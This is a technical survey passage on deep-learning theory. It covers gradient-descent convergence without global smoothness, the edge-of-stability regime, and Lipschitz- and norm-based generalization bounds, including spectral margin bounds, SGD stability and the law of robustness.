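- The activations are analytic (equal to a convergent power series near every point), which excludes ReLU.
- One layer must satisfy a rank condition. Wang proves that this holds if a layer near the output has more neurons than the number of training examples times the dimension of the data.

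For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, that sufficient width is more than 150 million neurons. Mu and Klabjan call this requirement highly unrealistic. Wang needs the condition to prove that the gradient cannot vanish along the path while the loss is still positive. For almost every starting point, the theorem guarantees convergence to the neighborhood of a stationary point, but not to a global minimum.

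### Letting the weights grow

In August 2026, Mu and Klabjan proved that a network with L layers satisfies a smoothness condition in which a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the norms of the weights replaces the constant β. Their result does not confine the weights to any region. The degree is 2L − 2 because the derivative with respect to one weight matrix contains the L − 1 others, and the curvature of the loss contains products of two such derivatives. In the two-weight example, L is 2 and the constant 3B² + 1 has degree 2 in B.

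Their step size shrinks as the weights grow. If the weights currently have norm R, it is

η = 1 / (c(1 + √Φ)(1 + R + R² + … + R^(2L−2))),

where c depends on the architecture and the data. The loss then falls at every step, by at least ηG²/(2L).

Convergence could still fail if the steps shrank so fast that training stalled. Mu and Klabjan rule this out by limiting how fast the weights can grow. The total decrease in the loss is finite, which limits the sum of ηG² over all steps. From this they show that R^(2L−2) grows no faster than T^((L−1)/L) after T steps. The step sizes therefore add up to at least a multiple of T^(1/L), and the smallest squared gradient norm is

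O(1/T^(1/L)).

Ignoring constants, gradient descent takes 10⁴ steps to reach a squared gradient norm of 0.01 with two layers and 10²⁰ with ten. Mu and Klabjan prove a rate of O(1/T) when the weights stay bounded, which reduces this to 100 steps at any depth. The ignored constants grow exponentially with depth in both cases.

The argument about how far the weights can travel leads to the same exponent. The radius of the ball is proportional to 1/ε, so β grows like (1/ε)^(2L−2). The number of steps is proportional to β/ε², so it grows like (1/ε)^(2L). Mu and Klabjan's method has the advantage of not needing a target ε in advance.

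The constants make the guaranteed steps extremely small. For a ten-layer tanh network with a linear output, a width of 512 and input values up to 1, c is at least 4 × 10¹⁴. With a standard initialization, the weight norm is about 70, so the step size would be around 10⁻⁴⁸.

In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan therefore replaced the constants with a single adjustable number and kept only the dependence on the loss and the weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting learning-rate schedule trained networks faster and more stably than constant learning rates of comparable size. The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, which used small batches and ten classes, because it applies to full-batch training of networks with a single output.

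The experiments on depth used networks whose layers share weights, so that adding layers does not add parameters. Deeper networks generally converged more slowly, except that the two-layer network's loss fell quickly at first but then leveled off above the others. No matching lower bound exists, so it is still unknown whether the rate must get worse with depth. The theorem also requires smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU.

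### Curvature that depends on the gradient or the loss

Another approach relates the curvature to a quantity that is easy to measure during training. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019) reports that curvature and gradient norm rise and fall together in language models. It therefore proposes (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which requires

‖Hessian‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁G.

The function x⁴ has no global smoothness constant, but it meets this condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) describes an algorithm for such functions that uses a step size of 1/L₀ and clips any gradient longer than L₀/L₁ to that length. At x = 10, the gradient of x⁴ is 4,000, so an ordinary step of size 1/16 would move x by 250, while the clipped step moves it by 1. The same paper cites experiments in which L₀ was thousands of times smaller than the global constant, so where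 the gradient is small, the algorithm can take much larger steps than that constant would allow.

Neural networks generally do not satisfy the condition. In the two-weight example, the gradient is zero at (t, 1/t) but the curvature is t² + 1/t², which exceeds any L₀ for large t. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² does not help, because the gradient at these points then grows only like λt while the curvature still grows like t². Alimisis and colleagues show that the condition also fails for simple two-layer networks, both with such a penalty and with balanced layers.

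They propose a bound that depends on the loss instead:

‖Hessian‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(Φ − Φ*).

The two-weight example satisfies this condition with H₁ = 3/λ once the penalty is added, because large weights then imply a large loss. Alimisis and colleagues prove the condition for deep linear networks with balanced layers, for two-layer networks with a penalty, and for a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a penalty. So most of these results still limit the weights, either directly or through the loss.

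In language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the estimated curvature fell roughly in proportion to the loss for much of early training. A step size based on the condition therefore grows as the loss falls. This may explain warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and increasing them. Alimisis and colleagues prove that, for losses that satisfy the condition, such a schedule converges faster than a fixed step size.

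But the curvature later rises. If both weights in the example start near zero and remain equal, the Hessian's norm falls from 1 to 0.5 as w₁w₂ rises to 1/2, then climbs to 2 at the minimum. Alimisis and colleagues observed a similar reversal in language models.

### The edge of stability

The descent lemma requires the step size to be below 2/β. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch training works at step sizes above this limit. They measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is at most β.

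For the quadratic loss ½ax², each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With a = 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the iterates alternate in sign but converge to the minimum at 0. A step size of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, so they diverge.

In neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then begin to oscillate, but training does not diverge. The sharpness stays at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss rises and falls from step to step while decreasing over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in a transformer and in fully connected and convolutional networks with smooth or ReLU activations.

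They also reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training. The sharpness, which had leveled off near 200, immediately started rising again and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. The step size was therefore limiting the sharpness, whereas someone applying the descent lemma takes the curvature as given and chooses a step size to suit it.

Keeping the step size within the lemma's limit can make training much slower. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training approximated infinitely small steps. The lemma would therefore require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. Better bounds on the sharpness cannot remove this difference, because the lemma rules out the larger step size even when the sharpness is known exactly.

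Cohen and colleagues also tried setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, the choice that follows from the lemma. A fixed step size based on the initial sharpness performed much better, although it often increased the loss. They conclude that proofs in which the loss falls at every step, including the one for (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, cannot describe training at reasonable step sizes. The same objection applies to the theorems by Wang and by Mu and Klabjan.

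The two-weight example shows how training can recover from a step that is too large. The sharpness of the loss at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², so a step size of 0.5 is stable only at minima where this sum is below 4. If training starts at (2.2, 0.5), near a minimum with a sharpness of about 5, the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.44 in seven steps as w₁w₂ swings around 1. But each swing reduces the difference between w₁² and w₂², which moves the weights toward flatter minima. By step 12 the loss is below 0.001, and the weights settle at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.9.

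In real networks, the sharpness typically ends much closer to the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that reproduces this. They proved that the final sharpness is just below 2/η for a large region of starting points.

Damian and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, called self-stabilization. As *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes it, the weights oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Averaged over a full oscillation, they follow the usual gradient plus a push toward lower sharpness. *Product-Stability* (2026) attempts to prove convergence in this regime.

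Cohen and colleagues' threshold applies only to full-batch training. With small batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a particular value, but larger steps and smaller batches lead to flatter regions. The sharpness rises less in wider networks. This fits neural tangent kernel theory, in which the Hessian hardly changes during training if the network is wide enough.

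## Do bounds on input sensitivity explain generalization?

Gradient descent can drive a large network's training loss close to zero even on random labels, which carry no information about new examples. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee good performance on new data. A theory of generalization has to explain why the generalization gap is small for networks trained on real labels. One proposed explanation is that these networks are not very sensitive to their inputs.

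### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can match random noise. Each of the n training inputs xᵢ gets an independent random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over the random signs, of the highest average of εᵢh(xᵢ) that any function h in the family can reach. For functions with values between −1 and 1, it is 0 if the family contains only one function and 1 if the family can match every pattern of signs.

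A bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough to control the complexity of linear functions. The Lipschitz constant of h(x) = w·x is the length of w. If this is at most L and every input has length at most B, the complexity on n inputs is at most LB/√n. With L = 1, B = 10 and 10,000 inputs, this bound is 0.1.

For classifiers, theorists usually combine the network with a loss based on the margin, here the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The ramp loss is 1 for misclassified examples, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. If R is the Rademacher complexity of the combined functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the family satisfies

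error on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The ramp has slope 1/γ, so a larger γ makes the loss less sensitive to the scores and tends to lower R, but it also penalizes more training examples.

### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

The linear result does not extend to the class of all functions with a small Lipschitz constant. The corners of a unit cube are at least 1 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant 2 can take the values +1 and −1 at the corners in any pattern. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a cube in 784 dimensions has about 10²³⁶ corners. A random sample of 60,000 corners almost certainly contains no repeats, so some function with constant 2 matches any signs assigned to it. The number of samples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the dimension.

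The same problem affects proofs that use only the Lipschitz constant of the loss and the distance between the training sample and the true distribution. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, derive a bound of order n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, halving this bound takes about 10²³⁹ times as many samples. If they assume the test data are independent, the rate improves to n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

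Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, point to generalization bounds that depend on this intrinsic dimension and the Lipschitz constant, but not necessarily on the number of parameters. However, even if a bound shrank as n^(−1/20), where n is the number of samples, halving it would require about a million times as many samples. A practical bound has to use the structure of the network as well as its sensitivity.

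### The spectrally normalized margin bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L, they define the spectral complexity

R_A = (ρ₁‖A₁‖ ⋯ ρ_L‖A_L‖) · (Σᵢ (rᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th activation and ‖Aᵢ‖ is a spectral norm. The number rᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

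‖X‖ R_A ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

apart from further logarithmic factors. These quantities enter the bound as follows:

- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖/n equals B/√n, as in the linear case.
- The first factor of R_A is the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.
- The second factor measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices. For residual networks, the identity matrix is a sensible reference, since layers close to it then contribute little.
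- W is the largest layer width. It appears only in a logarithm, and the number of weights does not appear at all.

Dividing by γ is essential because the Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles R_A and every margin without changing any prediction, and R_A/γ stays the same if γ is doubled too. Conversely, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the weight norms would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small.

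For example, a network might have three 100 × 100 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 2 and rows of length 1, which is typical of random initial weights. With all reference matrices set to zero, each rᵢ is 100, so R_A = 8 × (3 × 50^(2/3))^(3/2), or about 2,080. With 60,000 training inputs of length 10 and γ = 10, ‖X‖R_A/(γn) is 8.5, and multiplying by ln(W) gives 39. The bound is vacuous because 39 corresponds to an error rate of 3,900%, even before including the omitted constants. Reducing this term to 10% would take about 150,000 times as much data. With ten such layers instead of three, the term rises from 39 to about 30,000.

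### Covering a network layer by layer

The proof replaces the infinite family of networks with a finite list, called a cover. Every network in the family must produce nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The complexity of a finite list of N functions with values between −1 and 1 is at most √(2 ln N/n), so even a very long list can give a useful bound.

For a single layer, Bartlett and colleagues approximate the weight matrix by an average of k matrices, each with one nonzero entry. In a d × m matrix, that entry can be in any of dm positions and can be positive or negative, so there are at most (2dm)ᵏ such averages. The approximation error shrinks like 1/√k, so halving it requires quadrupling k, which also quadruples the bound on ln N.

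The proof then works through the network one layer at a time. If the approximate input to layer i is off by eᵢ₋₁ and the approximation of the layer itself adds an error εᵢ, the output is off by at most

eᵢ = ρᵢ(‖Aᵢ‖eᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ).

In the three-layer example with ReLU activations, the final error is at most 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. Later layers stretch the errors of earlier ones, which is how the product of spectral norms enters the bound. Early layers therefore need finer covers, but finer covers contain more matrices. The exponents of 2/3 in R_A come from choosing ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ to make the whole list as short as possible. A standard technique then combines covers of different precision into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

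Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks limited only by the product of their spectral norms, the Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to that product. Better covering arguments therefore cannot remove the product from the bound. A better bound has to use more information about the network or the data.

### Jacobians at the training points

Jacobian norms on actual data are usually much smaller than the product bound. A generalization bound could use these norms instead, but small Jacobians at the training points don't by themselves guarantee small Jacobians at other inputs. A network could be flat at every training point and steep in between, like Goodfellow's staircase.

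Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, solve this problem by changing the loss in the proof. They multiply together a set of indicators, one for each hidden-layer norm and one for each Jacobian between layers. An indicator is 1 while its quantity is at most a limit κ, falls linearly to 0 as the quantity rises to 2κ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The augmented loss is

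1 + (loss − 1) × (product of the indicators).

The augmented loss equals the original loss if all quantities are within their limits. If any quantity reaches twice its limit, the augmented loss is 1, the worst possible value. Wei and Ma set the limits to the largest values on the training data, so the training loss does not change. On new data, the augmented loss is never lower than the original, so an upper bound on it also applies to the original.

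The augmented loss changes slowly even where the network is steep, because the loss is flat there. This makes a small cover possible. But the indicators depend on Jacobians, so the Jacobians must change gradually too. The main theorem therefore requires smooth activations, and the proof has to account for the Jacobian between every pair of layers.

The resulting bound grows polynomially with depth rather than exponentially, but it can still be large. Suppose that in the three-layer example no Jacobian norm exceeds 2 and no hidden layer's output has norm above 10. Ignoring logarithms, the leading term of Wei and Ma's simplified theorem is then about 2,300, compared with 8.5 for the spectral bound, and it becomes the smaller one only at about 20 layers. The full theorem is less crude because it uses each Jacobian norm separately instead of replacing them all with the largest.

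Wei and Ma also penalized Jacobian norms during training and found that this improved test performance. In a 16-layer image classifier, the leading quantity in their full bound was much larger without batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of hidden layers. This difference may help explain why batch normalization improves generalization.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, use a different argument for ReLU networks, starting from a PAC-Bayesian bound that applies to a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound's main term is proportional to the distance of the weights from their initial values, divided by the size of the noise and by the square root of the number of training examples. The bound is therefore smaller when the network tolerates more noise.

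To transfer this result to the network without noise, they have to show that the noise hardly changes the outputs on either training or new data. They assume that, on the training data, hidden-layer outputs and Jacobians are small and no neuron's input is close to zero, so the noise cannot switch any neuron on or off. They then prove, one condition at a time, that these conditions also hold for most new data. Once the conditions for the earlier layers hold on new data, noise can hardly change the quantities in the next condition, so the PAC-Bayesian argument applies to that condition too.

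On MNIST networks with 40 neurons per layer and D layers, the new bound grew like 1.57ᴰ and the earlier spectral bounds like 2.15ᴰ, a difference in growth of about 6,600 times over 28 layers. The new bound started out orders of magnitude higher, because a single neuron with an input near zero is enough to inflate it, but it was lower than the spectral bounds in the experiment with 28 layers.

Loukas and colleagues connect sensitivity at the training points to the speed of training. A network's first layer adds the bias to the weighted input, so the gradient with respect to the input is the gradient with respect to the bias multiplied by the first weight matrix. If the bias changes slowly late in training, relative to the learning rate and the remaining error, the network must be insensitive to its input near the training points it has recently processed. To cover regions without training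 points, they analyze dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For steady training with dropout, they derive a generalization bound that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Some vacuous bounds also fail to reflect how generalization changes with the amount of data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks, 1,024 neurons wide, on MNIST. They trained each network one example at a time until it classified 99% of its m training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the bound by Bartlett and colleagues and a related one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by about 63% but increased the bounds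 by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

The bounds divide by √m, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the weights also ended up further from their initial values. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this growth does not occur in every training setup.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that a bound hold for every network in a family at once. In their linear example, each input consists of a signal that reveals the label and a long vector of random noise. Gradient descent multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results, so the weights contain the noise of every training example. This doesn't reduce accuracy on new data, because the new noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise. But if the noise in all the training examples is reversed, the classifier gets every one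 of them wrong.

The reversed dataset is just as likely to occur as the original. So for almost any dataset, gradient descent could have learned, from other data, a classifier that gets every example in the dataset wrong but has very low error on new data. A two-sided uniform bound must hold for this classifier too, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 100%. This is true even if the family contains only low-test-error classifiers that gradient descent would find. The result does not rule out useful uniform bounds for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

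### Can a vacuous bound rank networks?

Defenders argue that these bounds can show which of two networks generalizes better, even if their values are far too large. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of spectral norms rose along with the generalization gap during training and was higher for random labels. The product kept growing after the gap leveled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

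They also compared datasets by dividing each example's margin by R_A‖X‖/n. These normalized margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and random labels made them smaller on both. Before normalization, the margins for real and random CIFAR-10 labels looked similar, so the Lipschitz bound accounted for the difference. The finding that measured sensitivity and test error peak at the same network width also supports the defenders' case.

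But random labels change the task drastically, so a more demanding test compares networks that learn the same task with different training settings. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and stopped training each one at the same loss.

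Jiang and colleagues evaluated about 40 measures using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. A measure can score well by tracking a single setting. For example, one that ranked networks correctly by depth and otherwise at random would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results, which lowered this measure's score to 0.11.

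The measure based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalization gap, so networks with larger products tended to generalize better, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Many other norm-based measures failed in the same way, particularly when training involved more randomness. If gradient noise helps networks generalize, this fits Luo's model, in which the same noise raises spectral norms. The measures that performed best overall were based on how much the loss changes when the weights are perturbed.

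*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects that averages can hide consistent failures. It evaluates 24 of these measures in 1.6 million rankings. Each measure predicted the wrong direction of change every time in at least one set of experimental conditions. When only SVHN was considered, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions.

### What has changed since 2023

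Later work suggests that no single formula will meet all these requirements. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that bounds cannot be uniformly tight for overparameterized models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that norm-based bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights, which theory cannot yet predict.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call many measures fragile, because they change greatly when small adjustments to training leave the test error almost unchanged. One of their main examples is the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths through a network. It ignores the rescaling of neurons, so it should be more robust than most. They trained a ResNet-50 on small images of clothing:

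| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily as the training set grows |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and a million and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences. They found high instability in spectral measures too.

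Defenders reply that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, since the optimizer affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where the predictions change. In networks with normalization layers, they construct two training schedules that give the same function at every step, although the weight norms differ by orders of magnitude. Defenders also argue that the distribution of margins, or the distance from the initial weights, predicts generalization better than raw norms do. Zhang and Louis welcome such refinements but report that the trends in refined measures still reversed under mild changes.

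One proposal is to measure complexity by how likely random weights are to produce a function that fits the training data. The resulting bound is not vacuous and correctly ranks datasets by difficulty. However, it cannot distinguish between optimizers, and it is computed with a model of infinitely wide networks that does not learn features.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives norm-based bounds, using the activation's Lipschitz constant to limit how much each neuron's output can change as its weights move away from their initial values.

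*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) replaces the single worst-case number with a count, for each layer, of the directions in which the layer's inputs vary enough to noticeably affect the final output. The count depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change, so Lipschitz constants still matter. But apart from their effect on the count, they enter the bound only through a logarithm, whereas the spectral bound multiplies them. Li and Xu combine the counts into the Riemannian dimension, d, and prove a bound on the gap that is roughly proportional to √(d/n).

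They computed it for fully connected MNIST networks of different widths, alongside a measure based on the spectral bound:

| Width | Generalization gap | Spectral measure | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 64 million |
| 128 | 1.87% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 61 million |
| 256 | 1.91% | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 56 million |
| 512 | 1.86% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 53 million |
| 1,024 | 2.15% | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 53 million |
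| 2,048 | 1.60% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 50 million |
| 4,096 | 2.10% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 48 million |

The Riemannian dimension is between about 37 million and 300 million times smaller than the spectral measure, and it falls as the networks get wider. But with 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is still about 28 for the widest network, so the bound is vacuous. The calculation estimates the amplification by later layers with products of spectral norms, and Li and Xu expect local Lipschitz bounds such as those of Shi and colleagues to give smaller values. Computing a valid bound from the training data alone requires an additional condition on the network's features, and proving that trained networks meet it is an open problem.

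The table does not show that the Riemannian dimension ranks networks better. Kendall's τ between it and the generalization gap is only 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the spectral measure. The gaps differ by little more than half a percentage point, so both values may be mostly chance. For six ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10, the gap ranges from 5.8% to 7.5%, and the Riemannian dimension has a τ of 0.73. But predicting that deeper networks generalize better gives 0.87.

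## What does learning theory gain from bounds on parameter dependence?

Spectral margin bounds contain the product of the layer norms, so they can grow exponentially with depth. Bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its parameters can grow just as fast, but one classical proof of generalization uses only their logarithm, so even a very large bound weakens the resulting guarantee only slightly.

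### A finite grid of weights

Consider a list of N networks, fixed before anyone sees the training data, and a loss between 0 and 1. For a single network, the probability that the average loss on n training examples differs from the expected loss by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens for any of the N networks is at most N times as large. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list has a generalization gap of at most

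√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

For a million networks, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 3%.

As in the proof of the spectral margin bound, a finite list can stand in for the infinite class of networks with a given architecture. If the weights lie in a box and the output is Lipschitz in the weights, every network in the class is close to one whose weights lie on a finite grid. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that, for inputs between −1 and 1, changing each weight by at most h changes the output by at most

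(2CBW)ᴸ p h.

Here C is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, B is the largest absolute weight allowed, W is the largest layer width, L is the number of hidden layers and p is the number of parameters. C and B must be at least 1. The proof changes one weight at a time, and each of the p changes alters the output by at most (2CBW)ᴸh.

To represent every network to within ε, the grid therefore needs about B(2CBW)ᴸp/ε values for each weight. With p weights, the logarithm of the number of grid points is about

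ln N = p · (ln(Bp/ε) + L ln(2CBW)).

A network with 100 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 50,601 parameters. With C = B = 1, the exponential factor is 200⁵, or 320 billion, but it adds only about 26 per parameter to the logarithm. The other term adds about 16 for n = 60,000 training examples and ε = 1/√n.

For absolute error, with outputs and labels between −1 and 1, the textbook's theorem then bounds the generalization gap by about 24. The error cannot exceed 2, so this bound is vacuous. Replacing the factor 200⁵ by 1 would lower the bound only to 15. Raising B from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 10¹⁵ but multiplies the generalization bound by less than 1.5.

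The parameter count matters much more. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 4 billion examples, or 77,000 per parameter. Well-known image classifiers have more parameters than ImageNet has training images (1.2 million), and one has about 1,000 times as many. The grid argument doesn't explain why such networks generalize, but it gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out that they do.

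### Counting parameters when weights are unbounded

For some classes, the number of parameters limits complexity even without a bound on the weights. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with p parameters and L layers whose output is thresholded at zero, the VC dimension is at most a constant times pL ln p + pL².

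This fails for general activations. The function sin(wx) has a single parameter, but thresholding it at zero gives a class with infinite VC dimension, because the digits of a large w can encode any number of labels. If the weight is bounded, a finite grid of weights is enough again. When |x| ≤ 1, changing w by h changes sin(wx) by at most |h|, so about 100,000 values of w represent every function with |w| ≤ 1,000 to within 0.01.

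### The cost of searching the grid

The logarithm helps with the number of examples needed, but not with finding good weights. Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2020), in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, show both effects in one formula. They study ReLU networks that learn a Lipschitz function from noiseless examples. Their training algorithm draws K random weight vectors from a box and keeps the one with the lowest training error. For a large enough network, the probability that its average error on new data exceeds ε is at most

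exp(−K/Aᵖ) + 2 exp(p ln A − ε⁴n/c), with A = (cτ)^τ/ε².

The number τ is both the width of the hidden layers and the total number of layers, including the input and output layers, and c is a constant. A grows at least exponentially with depth. The number of examples n only has to be large compared with p ln A, while the number of draws K has to be large compared with Aᵖ.

For a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1 and ε = 0.5, the smallest network the theorem allows has ten hidden layers of 12 neurons and 1,441 parameters. Even if c were 1, the guarantee would require about 720,000 examples and 10^19,500 random draws. The theorem does not cover gradient descent, which is a far better search method.

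### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

The grid argument has to hold for every network in the box, including those that training would never produce. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) studies the training algorithm instead. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expected generalization gap is then also at most ε, because training examples and new examples differ only in whether the network has trained on them, and stability limits how much that can change the expected loss.

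To bound ε, they compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent with the same starting weights and the same random choices. The two datasets have n examples each and differ in one. Suppose that, as a function of the weights, the loss on every example has Lipschitz constant G and smoothness constant β. A step of size η can increase the distance between the two runs' weights in two ways:

- If both runs use the same example, their gradients differ only because their weights do. The distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ.
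- If the step uses the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/n, each run moves by at most ηG. The distance grows by at most 2ηG.

At the end of training, the losses differ by at most G times the distance between the weights.

If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/β, steps on shared examples cannot increase the distance. The stability bound is then 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes. For G = 1, η = 0.01 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.2.

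Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the distance can grow at every step. With η = 1/β, the step size that the descent lemma favors, it could double each time. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink as c/t, where t is the step number. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which typically takes many steps, and by then the step size is small. From step t₀ to step T, the distance grows by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a loss between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

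(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With c = G = 1 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.04 for β = 1, 3.6 for β = 10 and 8.9 for β = 100. As β grows, the bound approaches T/n, the number of passes over the data, so it is vacuous after one pass.

This argument therefore fails when the constants are exponentially large, because it uses β and G themselves rather than their logarithms. A smaller c can compensate for a large β, but then the weights hardly move. If β is a million and c is a millionth, the step sizes over those ten passes add up to only 0.000014.

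Several common training techniques improve the constants. Clipping limits G, dropout reduces it, and weight decay of strength μ replaces β with β − μ. But for deep networks the theorem again needs a bounded parameter region, and β may be infinite even within that region if the network uses ReLU. Stability research has since turned to other optimizers, as in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026).

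### The law of robustness

A grid of weights can also show that small networks must be sensitive to their inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d-dimensional inputs, scaled to have length about 1, and noisy labels. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. A model can push its mean squared training error well below σ² only by fitting some of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, every model in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε has an input-side Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

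(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n points. But a network that fits them with close to n parameters must have a Lipschitz constant at least of order √d, where d is the dimension of the data. Keeping the constant from growing with d takes about nd parameters. For 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, that is 10 million parameters instead of 10,000.

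The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, but its standard deviation over random points is only about 0.03.

Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant Λ is fixed and labels of +1 and −1 are then assigned by coin flips. The function cannot be close to +1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share, so for at least one of these values, the probability of being close to it is at most about exp(−d/Λ²). The probability that the function fits all n points is then at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). For a list of N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times this bound, so almost certainly none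 fits unless Λ is at least of order √(nd/ln N). The functions on the list come from the grid of weights, and ln N is p times a logarithm.

The law is close to optimal for distributions such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. One can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each input xᵢ and add up the bumps. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that the bumps overlap little, so the Lipschitz constant stays moderate. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, which matches the law's nd.

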